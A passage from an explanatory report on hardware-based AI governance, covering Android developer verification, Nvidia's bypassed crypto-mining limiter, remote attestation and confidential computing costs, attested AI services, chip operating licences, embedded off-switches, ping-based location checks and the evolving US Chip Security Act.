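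Google's reason for registering developers is to reduce malware. Forsythe (2026), Google's head of product for Android app safety, reported in *Android developer verification* over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. That is a good reason to worry about sideloading, but it does not show how much registration would reduce malware, since a criminal may be able to register under someone else's name.

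Android's developer verification rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from seven stores. It will reach other countries from January 2027, and over several months it will extend to every source of apps (Pogorelec, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, 2026). The rule covers phones that ship with Google's services. According to F-Droid, which runs a store for open-source apps, these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China (The Hacker News, *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries*, 2026).

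There are three ways round the full requirement, all of them official:

- Students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 50 devices without paying or showing identification. The cap was 20 until Google raised it.
- Anyone can install an unregistered app from a computer with adb, a tool for developers.
- Owners can turn on an "advanced flow" on the phone itself. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, describes the steps: change a setting, authenticate, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. After that, the owner can allow unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely. The delay is there to disrupt scams in which someone pressures the victim into installing an app.

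More than 40 organisations have signed an open letter against the plan, according to TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google*. They object to Google acting as gatekeeper for apps it does not distribute, and fear that Google could disable any app anywhere. EFF, a digital rights group that signed the letter, argues that registration could help Google protect its store from competitors. The campaign site Keep Android Open claims that the change irrevocably takes away owners' right to run the software they choose. That claim is overstated while the advanced flow exists, but Google wrote the exemptions and could narrow them in a later update.

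Google says registered apps account for over 99% of installs. This suggests that most people will notice little, but an app with thirty users barely affects a count of installs. The check covers who the developer is, not what the app does. A chip with the same rule would run Kimi K3 if Moonshot AI had registered.

### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021 Nvidia tried something closer to a chip that blocks one kind of computation. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, it announced that the driver for a new graphics card, the RTX 3060, would detect mining of Ethereum, one of the largest cryptocurrencies, and cut the mining speed by about half. Mining Ethereum meant computing hashes, and a card's earnings depended largely on how fast it did so. Miners were buying up graphics cards that were already scarce, and Nvidia said it wanted the new cards to reach gamers.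 The same announcement introduced a separate line of processors for miners, so the limiter also helped Nvidia sell different products to the two groups.

The limiter slowed the card as described, from 40–45 million hashes a second to 20–25 million, according to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*. It did not affect other kinds of mining, as ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* noted. Nvidia said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes the chain of signed firmware in the Ampere generation, which includes the RTX 3060.

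The limiter failed about three weeks after the card went on sale on 25 February, because Nvidia had released a developer driver containing internal code that removed the limit in some configurations. The driver was genuine, so nobody needed to forge a signature. Nvidia admitted the mistake in mid-March, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*.

Nvidia responded with rollback protection. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* reported that RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May required a new driver or a later one. Cards already sold did not have this requirement, so their owners could presumably keep the faulty driver. Nvidia also put the limiter on new versions of the more powerful RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Is Halving the Ethereum Hash Rate*.

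The revised limiter lasted longer. Mining software recovered about 70% of full speed by August 2021, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limiter no longer served a purpose.

Nvidia had an easier detection problem than an AI regulator would have. Ethereum's algorithm was public, and every miner had to follow it exactly or the network would reject the result. An AI user, by contrast, can alter a model's file or program and still get useful answers. But Nvidia was protecting the supply of gaming cards, not enforcing a treaty, so it may not have used the strongest protection it could build. The failure is therefore weaker evidence about locks designed into data-centre chips from the start.

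### Why some locks last longer

People have bypassed the iPhone's lock many times, but Apple can usually issue a fix and then stop phones from returning to the old version, because it designs the processor, writes the operating system and runs the store. Console makers have similar control, and can also ban modified machines from online play, which gives owners a reason to accept updates. Nvidia controlled the graphics card, its firmware and its driver, but not the mining software or the rest of the computer, and miners had no reason to install a driver that halved their income.

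An AI data centre is more like the miner's computer than like an iPhone. Its owner employs engineers, chooses when to update and doesn't need an online service from Nvidia to run a model. The security module CNAS proposes would change this by stopping any chip that fell behind on updates. It would also give whoever issued the updates the degree of control over data centres that Apple has over phones.

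These locks also restrict people who are doing nothing wrong. Nvidia's limiter halved the earnings of a gamer who mined Ethereum overnight, and Android's hobbyist account does not let a student share an app with 51 friends. AI chips have more varied lawful uses, and those uses change faster. When Nvidia announced the limiter, it acknowledged that users constantly find new applications for its GPUs, and gave weather simulation and gene sequencing as examples. An authority could hardly sign every new version of such programs.

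It could instead give developers certificates for signing their own programs, as Apple does. The research would then continue with little delay, but the chip would run anything a certificate holder signed, including a program that loads Kimi K3.

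## Attestation: proving what a machine is running

A computer can let its owner run any program and still keep a record of what it started. In remote attestation, a chip signs that record so that someone elsewhere can check it. The owner of an attesting machine can still run Kimi K3 but should not be able to pass it off as a different model.

### Recording what starts

Secure boot stops the machine when a component fails its check. Measured boot, the basis of attestation, lets everything run and takes notes. Before each component starts, the component before it computes its hash and adds that hash to a register, a small piece of protected memory:

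new value = H(old value, H(component)).

The chip sets the register to zero when the power comes on. After that, software can change the register only by adding an entry. It cannot erase an entry or set the register to a value of its choice.

Real hashes are too long to follow on paper, so this example uses a toy version of H that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the component's fingerprint and keeps the last two digits. The machine starts its firmware (fingerprint 12), then an operating system (35) and then an AI program (58). On a second machine, someone has altered the operating system, which changed its fingerprint to 36.

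| Component | Register on the original machine | Register on the altered machine |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 |
| Firmware | 12 | 12 |
| Operating system | 7 × 12 + 35 = 119, so 19 | 7 × 12 + 36 = 120, so 20 |
| AI program | 7 × 19 + 58 = 191, so 91 | 7 × 20 + 58 = 198, so 98 |

Anyone who expects 91 and receives 98 knows that something has changed. The altered operating system now controls the machine and can record false fingerprints for whatever starts after it, for instance by running another AI program while recording the fingerprint 58. But the firmware recorded the altered system's own fingerprint before it ran, so hiding the change would require a further entry that takes the register from 20 to 91. A fingerprint of 51 would do this in the toy version, while finding such an entry with SHA-256 is practically impossible.

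As with secure boot, each stage has to measure the next one correctly, starting with the code in read-only memory. The register also reflects only what someone chose to measure. If a setting outside the program controls whether the machine saves its users' messages, an operator can change that setting without changing the register's value of 91.

### From a record to a proof

The owner of the altered machine could claim that the register reads 91, so the chip has to sign the value. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026) explains that each of its recent data-centre GPUs has a private signing key that software, firmware and the host computer never have access to. A typical exchange with a verifier goes as follows.

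1. The verifier chooses a random number *n* that it has not used before and sends it to the machine.
2. The chip writes a report *r* containing *n*, the measurement *M* and the versions of its firmware, and computes the signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*r*)) with its private key.
3. The machine sends back *r*, *s* and a certificate, which is the chip's public key signed by the manufacturer. Often there is a chain of certificates, each vouching for the next.
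4. The verifier checks the chain, starting from the manufacturer's public key, and then uses the chip's public key to check *s*.
5. The verifier confirms that *r* contains *n*, looks up *M* in a published list of hashes, and rejects firmware versions with known flaws.

Without the random number, the owner could save a report while approved software was running and send it again after switching to other software. The owner could also forward the verifier's request to another machine that is running approved software and return that machine's report. To prevent this, the approved software creates a new key pair and puts the public key in its report. The verifier then encrypts everything it sends with that key, so only the machine that produced the report can read it.

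A customer can leave the last two steps to Nvidia, whose attestation service compares the reports from the GPU and the main processor with reference values. This is convenient, but the customer then relies on Nvidia both to make a GPU that reports accurately and to check its reports.

### Keeping the operator out

A measurement describes software at the moment it starts. Someone who controls the machine might afterward alter the software in memory or read the data it is working on. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that is meant to prevent both. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how a TEE encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation, which protects the data even if an attacker controls the operating system. However, researchers have broken several TEEs, especially when they had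 physical access to the hardware.

TEEs differ in how much they hold:

- A process enclave protects a single program. Intel's SGX is the best-known example. Its early versions had little memory, and developers had to write programs specially for it.
- A confidential virtual machine protects a simulated computer with its own operating system. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX both work this way. Existing programs run inside largely unchanged, but the verifier has far more code to worry about.
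- GPU confidential computing, which Nvidia introduced commercially with the H100's generation, extends the protection of a confidential virtual machine to a GPU. The two encrypt what they send each other.

A large language model needs the second and third together. The GPU's report does not identify the model, so the virtual machine's has to. Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models for customers inside TEEs, measures a small boot program and a configuration file. The boot program runs first, enforces the file's requirements, collects the GPU's attestation and adds the result to the signed report. If the file includes the hash of the weights, and the boot program checks the weights against it, a verifier can tell an approved model from Kimi K3.

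### Nvidia's multi-GPU support

This technology can now protect several GPUs as a group, so descriptions from early 2025 that limit it to one GPU are out of date. On Nvidia's Hopper generation, a customer can form a protected group by taking all the GPUs attached to a server, but the links between them are unencrypted. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts the links. Its B300 servers can be divided among customers in protected groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs (Yin and Wang 2026, *The Serialized Bridge*). Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, so all of Kimi K3 would fit in one group.

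The third version, for the Rubin generation, covers a whole rack, which Nvidia describes as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 main processors and the connections between them. The cloud company CoreWeave had the first such rack running in early June 2026.

Attestation gives a customer with several GPUs incomplete evidence. Yin and Wang, of the confidential-computing company Phala, found that a customer on a B300 server can verify the virtual machine, the GPUs and the apparent health of the links between the GPUs, but not the host's program that set up the links or the routing tables that determine where data on them may go. For those, the customer has to trust whoever runs the server. A customer with a single GPU doesn't have this problem.

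### What the protection costs

GPU confidential computing barely slows arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delays come from traffic between the main processor and the GPU, which has to pass through an encrypted staging area. In their tests, each transfer had a fixed set-up time of roughly 330 microseconds, so a program that sends many small messages slows down more than one that sends a few large ones.

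This explains why published figures for the same hardware differ so much. The standard software for running language models makes many small crossings because they add almost no delay on an unprotected GPU. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports Tinfoil's measurements, while Nvidia tested software that it had helped to adapt.

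| Test on recent Nvidia GPUs | Source | Effect of the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Running a 397-billion-parameter model with adapted software | Nvidia | 1–7.5% less output |
| Running models of 26–35 billion parameters with standard software | Yin and Wang | 13–27% less output |
| Running the very large model Kimi K2.6 on eight GPUs with standard software | Verma and Drean | 49–118% longer wait for each piece of text |
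| Fine-tuning models of 31 and 70 billion parameters on eight GPUs | Verma and Drean | 18–32% less training done |

Much of the loss is avoidable. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of it for one model by changing a single setting, and cut the time to load another from 287 seconds to 8.4. With adapted software, Verma and Drean measured an increase in waiting time of as little as about 1%. Most of these independent figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little. Nvidia's claim of "up to 98%" of normal performance is accurate, but only two of the 14 settings in its own benchmark reached that level.

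Whether a government could require this of every AI company depends on how much extra cost is acceptable. For hardware guarantees in general, Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that 1–2% is acceptable in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations demand it and 20% with high-level support. Nvidia's results for running models are mostly within or near the 5%, but the training results are higher. A machine that does 18% less work needs about 22% more time for the same job, and one that does 32% less needs about 47% more. Better software may bring these numbers down. None of these tests involved training a large model from scratch on thousands of chips.

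### When proof becomes a restriction

Attestation restricts what people run only when someone withholds something they need until their machine has attested. Otherwise, the machine's owner can run Kimi K3 and let the report show it, or refuse to produce a report.

Usually, a decryption key is withheld until the machine passes attestation. Say an AI company wants a hospital to run its proprietary model on the hospital's own servers, so that patient records never leave the building. The company sends the hospital the encrypted weights. The hospital starts a confidential virtual machine containing the company's program, and the virtual machine attests to a key broker, a service that holds the key. If the measurements match, the broker releases the key into protected memory, where the program decrypts the weights. Nvidia describes this procedure in its design for such installations, which keeps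 the unencrypted model hidden from the host.

If the hospital's engineers remove a safety filter from the program, the measurement changes and the broker does not release the key. The hospital owns the servers and has the weights on disk, but it can run the model only with software that the company accepts. According to Nvidia, the customer gets more predictable costs and control over its data, while the company keeps exclusive control of the model. Nvidia also says that Dell and SpaceXAI already use the technology to protect model weights on customers' premises.

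The broker's control is strongest at start-up. Nvidia notes that attestation typically happens once and adds no delay to users' requests after that. An AI company that changed its mind about the hospital could refuse the key at the next restart, but a copy already running would continue unless its program required regular renewal.

Anyone can download Kimi K3's unencrypted weights, so there is no decryption key to withhold. A government that wanted to restrict the model would have to make something else conditional on attestation. For example, cloud companies could refuse to host unattested models, or banks could refuse to connect to them. Neither measure would affect someone who runs the model at home for private use.

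Users would find it harder to do without the performance of the chip itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest firmware that needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator, given only after auditors have received evidence of permitted use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists a milder measure, a cap on the computing power available to unattested workloads. Under such a cap, the person with Kimi K3 could either let the machine report the model or accept a slower chip. Whoever controlled whether chips run at full speed would have power over all models, whereas a company that holds the key to its own model has power over only that one.

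### Services that attest to their users

The most widespread use of attestation in AI reverses the roles. The user's phone is the verifier, and it withholds the user's data until the company's data centre proves what it is running.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) explains that a large model in a data centre has to read a request in unencrypted form to answer it, and that outside researchers generally cannot verify a company's promise not to keep the request. Apple built a service, also called Private Cloud Compute, to run the more demanding AI features of its phones and computers on servers whose software outsiders can inspect. Apple records each software release in a public log. According to Apple's description, which ComputerBase reproduces, a phone encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in that log. Apple could still write a version that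 saved everyone's requests, but to use it Apple would have to put it in the log, where researchers could find it.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres and Nvidia's GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises to publish all the binaries, the files that the machines execute, and to give researchers access to live servers set up for testing. It also describes a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, where entries can be added but not removed. Software attestation for components that could leak users' data relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so compromising one vendor should not be enough to fake it. The protections were to arrive gradually during a preview period that summer.

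*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Google's contribution includes an open-source version of the software that runs beneath the virtual machines. This goes further than most confidential computing, which treats that layer as untrusted and leaves it out of the attestation evidence. Apple's phones still accept only software that Apple has approved, even when that software runs in Google's buildings.

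Some parts of the service remain out of public view. Apple commissioned an independent auditor to examine the controls for the system that prepares its servers. A matching hash also does not mean that the software is free of flaws. In August 2026 Apple paid $150,000 to Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of a security company, for finding a vulnerability in Private Cloud Compute (Amir, 2026, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*). This was probably both a failure of the protection and a success of letting outsiders inspect it.

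WhatsApp's Private Processing handles requests, such as summarising unread messages, in confidential virtual machines so that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, should not be able to read them. The app compares the attestation with a log that a third party keeps. Trail of Bits, a security company that audited the design, particularly stressed that measurements can be incomplete. Settings and start-up options can change what a program does without changing its hash, so the measurement has to include every one that affects privacy.

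Outsiders can check less of Google's service, Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. For the first release, Google relied on an external auditor to validate the design and listed deeper independent verification as a future plan. The auditor, NCC Group (2025), reported a number of findings and reasonable coverage of everything in scope, but with gaps for some components, including part of the attestation. A user therefore has to trust Google and the audit. Google has since continued to build hardware for this purpose. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported on Google's first confidential version of its AI chip, which uses AMD's main processors.

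Tinfoil runs open-weight models for paying customers and publishes the source code of the software inside its TEEs. A customer's software checks the attestation before sending any data. The attestation report contains a hash of the compiled program in the TEE, so the customer also needs evidence that this program was built from the published source. The strongest evidence is a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the source and get an identical file. Many projects instead use an outside build service that signs a statement about what it compiled, so customers have to trust that service.

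Companies without Apple's resources can build something similar. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source system for Intel TDX and the H100, tested with an eight-billion-parameter model. Its own checks added less than 10% to the GPU time for each request, on top of the overhead of the confidential hardware. The system avoided most of the overhead of attestation by reusing a recent result for many requests.

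### Auditors as another kind of user

A phone that checks what software Apple's servers are running does much of what an inspector would do under an AI treaty. A 2026 study from the Technical Governance Fellowship of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) examines how similar the two tasks are. MIRI is a nonprofit that advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

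1. Companies already build attested AI services because customers want privacy.
2. Anyone can verify such a service by requesting an attestation and reading the published code, without seeing any user's data.
3. The company could add rules to the measured software. It might have to log the computing power used for each request, for example, or apply a safety filter.
4. An auditor could then confirm by the same procedure that the rules are in force, again without reading anyone's conversations.
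5. Governments would therefore be adding requirements to an existing system, which is easier than persuading companies to build a new one.

The premise about incentives is the most attractive part. Under most proposals for hardware governance, chip makers would spend years on features their customers don't want, whereas Nvidia, Apple and Google are developing attestation for commercial reasons. Zero-knowledge proofs can also check answers without trusted hardware, but according to the study, they slow a model down by several orders of magnitude.

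Attestation designed for those commercial purposes is not enough for an inspector. A WhatsApp user only wants to know that one server is treating one message properly, but an inspector also wants to know what the rest of the data centre is doing. The operator can start an approved model in one confidential virtual machine and a forbidden one in another, and both attestations will be accurate. The study gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 FLOP per second. If its owner hides 1% of that capacity, the hidden part performs 10^17 FLOP per second and reaches 10^24 FLOP, the stricter threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 116 days.

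To find the missing 1%, the study suggests comparing the attested workloads with the building's electricity use and network traffic. Inspectors could also repeat randomly chosen jobs, or test whether a GPU holds the weights it is supposed to by giving it a calculation it could finish in time only if those weights were already in memory. The study describes the problem as unsolved and gives a pessimistic assessment of whether all the computation can be accounted for, even at a known site.

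It names hardware auditability as the largest gap. Researchers can read published source code and recompile it, but they cannot look inside a finished chip and confirm that it matches its design. The designs are also mostly secret. The manufacturers' signing keys are another problem, because anyone with access to them could certify a key that belongs to no chip and use it to sign a report of any measurement. The verifier would find nothing wrong at any of the protocol's five steps.

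This risk is tolerable for a phone user, because Nvidia and Intel have little to gain and a great deal to lose from forging reports about a request to summarise an email. The stakes are much higher between rival states, and one of them may be putting pressure on the manufacturers. The study cites open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan, as a sign that hardware could become easier to audit. Some of these designs are already used in commercial products. Even with an open design, auditors would still need to check the factory.

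Apple's use of two independent vendors gives partial protection against forgery, since a forger would need help from both. But the vendors it names for its service in Google's data centres are Google, Intel and Nvidia, all American. The Chinese government would have little reason to regard any two of them as independent of the US government, and according to the study, a treaty probably could not rely on hardware vendors from a single country.

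## Chips that need a licence or a known location to run

A government that cannot withhold Kimi K3 could still restrict use of the chips needed to run it. An operating licence is a signed, temporary permission, and an AI chip slows down or stops without one. A location check times a chip's replies to calculate the farthest away it could be. These tools let an authority control whether and where a chip runs and how much work it does, but not which model it runs.

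### Licences that work offline

A basic licence is a short file that contains one chip's identity, an allowance of computation, an expiry date and a number that stops the owner from using the same file twice. The authority signs the file. The chip already holds the authority's public key, so it can check the signature without a network connection. It then checks that the file is for this chip, has not expired and has not been used before. If so, the chip adds the allowance to a counter, which falls as the chip computes. When the counter reaches zero, the chip slows or stops. The owner can receive the file by email or carry it into the building on a memory stick. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a scheme of this kind in 2024 under the name "offline licensing".

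An H100 running at its peak rate of 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second would use up an allowance of 1.2 × 10^21 operations in a week. If it were busy only half the time, the same allowance would last two weeks. The expiry date covers chips that sit idle, but it is harder to enforce than the counter, which doesn't need a clock. Unless the chip has its own battery-powered clock, it has to take the date from its host computer, and the owner can set that computer's clock back.

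CNAS also proposed operating licences in 2024. It compared them to the keys that unlock commercial software, and noted that some hardware already requires such licences. In its design, each chip's security module requires a licence specific to that chip, and the manufacturer or a regulator renews the licence periodically. CNAS says licences would help with enforcement if the owner obtained the chip in breach of export controls, or if the user refuses to take part in a legally required verification process.

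CNAS proposed introducing the licences in stages. The first could arrive in firmware updates for chips going to places with a high risk of smuggling. Later chips would show evidence of tampering, which may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, and still later ones would resist tampering well enough to reduce the need for inspections. To encourage chip makers to build these features, CNAS suggested that the US government promise them access to particular export markets in return. For example, it might relax its usual refusal to license exports to lower-risk customers in China.

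A licence could indirectly affect which models people run, because an authority could refuse to renew it after learning that someone had run Kimi K3. The authority would have to learn this from an inspection or an attestation report, since the same number of operations reduces the counter by the same amount whichever model is running. Even after a refusal, the chip could keep running Kimi K3 until its current allowance ran out.

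### An off-switch in thousands of parts

James Petrie's design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, so an attacker has no single module to target. Each block controls a simple circuit that the chip needs to work properly. For example, a block might control a switch that sends data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If the switch stops, the chip's results are wrong.

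Every block needs its own licences:

1. The block generates a nonce, which is a random 128-bit number, and the chip's owner passes it to the authority.
2. The authority signs a licence for that nonce and returns it.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance.
4. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block halts the circuit it controls.

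Petrie chose a design in which the chip stops when no new licence arrives, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection.

The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Suppose a million chips have 10,000 blocks each, and every block receives two licences a day for five years. The authority would then sign licences for about 3.65 × 10^13 nonces, out of 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible ones. The chance that a new nonce repeats any of them is about 10^−25.

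Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would account for

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005,

or 0.5% of the chip. This leaves out whatever collects the nonces and delivers the licences, though Petrie suggests that a small processor already on the chip could do that.

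In the example above, the authority would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second, unless one signature could cover many blocks. A group of servers could probably manage this. A long outage would stop every chip, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days and emergency ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices.

Each block's allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip powers on. This would help against smuggling, because a smuggler has to unplug a chip to ship it. When the chip restarts in another country, it has no allowance, and its old licences don't match its new nonces. But after a power cut, a hospital would have to reach the authority before any of its chips could work again, even if they had several days' allowance left when the power failed.

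The scheme also depends on how well the authority looks after its keys. A thief who copied them could issue unlimited licences. If the authority lost every copy, the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

A chip could contain several kinds of licensing block, so that one unforeseen weakness would not unlock all of them. One kind uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, and the licensing authority keeps a copy. For each licence, the block picks 50 positions at random and the authority replies with the bits at those positions. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most 5,000 bits. Someone who had recorded every reply would know about 25 of the next 50 bits and would have to guess the other 25 or so, which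 have about 2^25, or 34 million, possible combinations. If the block allowed one attempt per second, trying them all would take a little over a year.

The embedded off-switch is still a design, and Ansari's survey found no working prototype. Petrie's main goal is to stop a secret project with about a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, so unlocking a few would not defeat the switch's purpose. Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware switch that would use security hardware already on the chips. It would be the fastest to deploy, but it would have a single point of failure that a sophisticated physical attacker could target.

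### How a delay limits a distance

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Suppose a computer in a known place sends a message to a chip and receives the reply after a time *T*. The message and the reply together covered twice the distance between them, so the chip is at most

*d* = *cT* / 2

away, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply after 20 milliseconds puts the chip within 300,000 × 0.02 / 2 = 3,000 kilometres.

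The true distance is usually much shorter because light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to answer. These delays make the estimate less precise, but they cannot cause it to rule out the chip's real position. A reply that takes more than about 133 milliseconds rules out no location, because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart.

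Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, using the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted "landmark" server in Singapore contacts the chip and times its reply. A reply within 12 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,800 kilometres away. It therefore cannot be on the Chinese mainland or the island of Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, which is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. Each landmark limits the chip's location to a circle around it, so using several narrows the location to the area where the circles overlap.

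The chip signs each reply, as in attestation, so no other computer in Malaysia can reply in its place. A smuggler could leave a computer in Malaysia to relay the landmark's message to a chip in China, but the round trip to China would delay the reply.

An owner can delay a chip's reply to make it seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, provided that the signing key has stayed inside it. A slow reply could mean that the chip is in China, or only that the network was congested. Getting no reply is equally ambiguous, since a technician may have switched the machine off for repairs.

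Transformer points out that satellite positioning signals are too weak to reach chips inside data centres and are easy to fake.

### What location checks can find

According to Transformer, smugglers usually import the chips legally into Malaysia or another third country through a shell company, which relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The Financial Times found that chips worth about $1 billion had reached China in three months.

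The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has few people to investigate chip smuggling. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) that the bureau did not know which exported chips to investigate first. Signal timing would show only roughly which country a chip was in, but Fist thought this was enough to separate chips that were very likely not smuggled from those worth investigating. The method suits this modest use because an investigator can follow up a slow reply without anyone shutting down the chip.

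Transformer reports that at least one demonstration has already worked on H100s, using landmarks on Google Cloud Run, an ordinary commercial service. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations also told Reuters that the company tracks the location of its own AI chips for security. These cases show that current chips can give signed replies quickly enough. They are weaker evidence about smuggled chips because a smuggler, unlike Google, wants to hide where the chips are.

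The cost seems low. Transformer cites IAPS estimates that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million, and that the system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each. The landmarks would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or less if existing cloud servers can serve as landmarks. IAPS thought the work might take as little as six months.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. The software could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't discuss whether the software could prevent smuggling. The software is for customers who want to track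 their own chips, so a smuggler could presumably choose not to use it.

Location checks don't detect who is using a chip or which model it is running. If a Chinese company rents GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, the GPUs will pass every location check, even if they are running Kimi K3. A location check also doesn't by itself stop a chip in the wrong place from working. To do that, the authority could renew a chip's licence only if the chip replies to a location check fast enough.

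### How the Chip Security Act changed

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who has worked as a particle physicist and designed computer chips, originally planned a bill to track exported chips and prevent them from starting up if they lacked a licence under export controls. Foster described the plan to Reuters in May 2025 and acknowledged that the second aim would be technically harder.

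The *Chip Security Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2025 with Representative Bill Foster among its sponsors, would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. It would not have required chips to have a licence to run. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location checks.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, compared it with the original and found that several deadlines had doubled. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and another sponsor, then offered a further version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) keeps the committee's main deadlines but loosens some of the obligations.

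| | Original bill, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirements | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Show whether the chip has gone to a forbidden destination, as far as practicable | The same, as far as the Commerce Department's own recommendations support it |
| Reports when a check fails | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Optional |
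| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Adopting stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if the department finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

The two 2026 versions may not require the chip itself to do anything. A "chip security mechanism" can be a periodic inspection, a ping-based check of the kind described above, or an "attestation", which here means a company's statement that it can account for all its chips, not a signed report from the hardware. The Commerce Department would choose among these, and under the June amendment it could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Rehman objects that the bill requires "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, so an owner who knew the date could move chips before the inspectors arrived. The worry is reasonable, but the wording also lets the department make inspections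 random.

Huizenga's amendment differs most from Foster's second aim in its rules of construction, which specify how the law should not be interpreted. Under these rules, nothing in the amendment directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. Nor does anything in it direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The rules don't prohibit the department from imposing either requirement. The amendment also calls for the department to study ways of preventing unauthorised use, their effect on performance, and the cost of defeating them on a large number of chips.

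The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States, or to chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres. The department could waive them if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. Under the amendment, the department would also consider whether to relax export rules for chips with security mechanisms, similar to the incentive CNAS proposed. The amendment would allow the government to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, which raises privacy questions.

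The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would need the equivalent of ten more full-time government employees and cost $12 million through 2031. Some companies that don't need an export licence would still have to give the department information about their chips, which the office expects them to have readily available.

### Whether the industry could do it

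The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has opposed the bill throughout. In July 2025, it and other industry groups asked Congress to fully review technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026, it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America.

Foster gave a different account to MIT Technology Review in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, Nvidia's representatives told Foster privately that the company could implement the measures. Foster said they never put this in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

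This is one sponsor's recollection of private conversations, so it would be weak evidence by itself. But it agrees with the H100 demonstration and with the independent experts Reuters interviewed in 2025. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs also contain the signing keys that location checks need.

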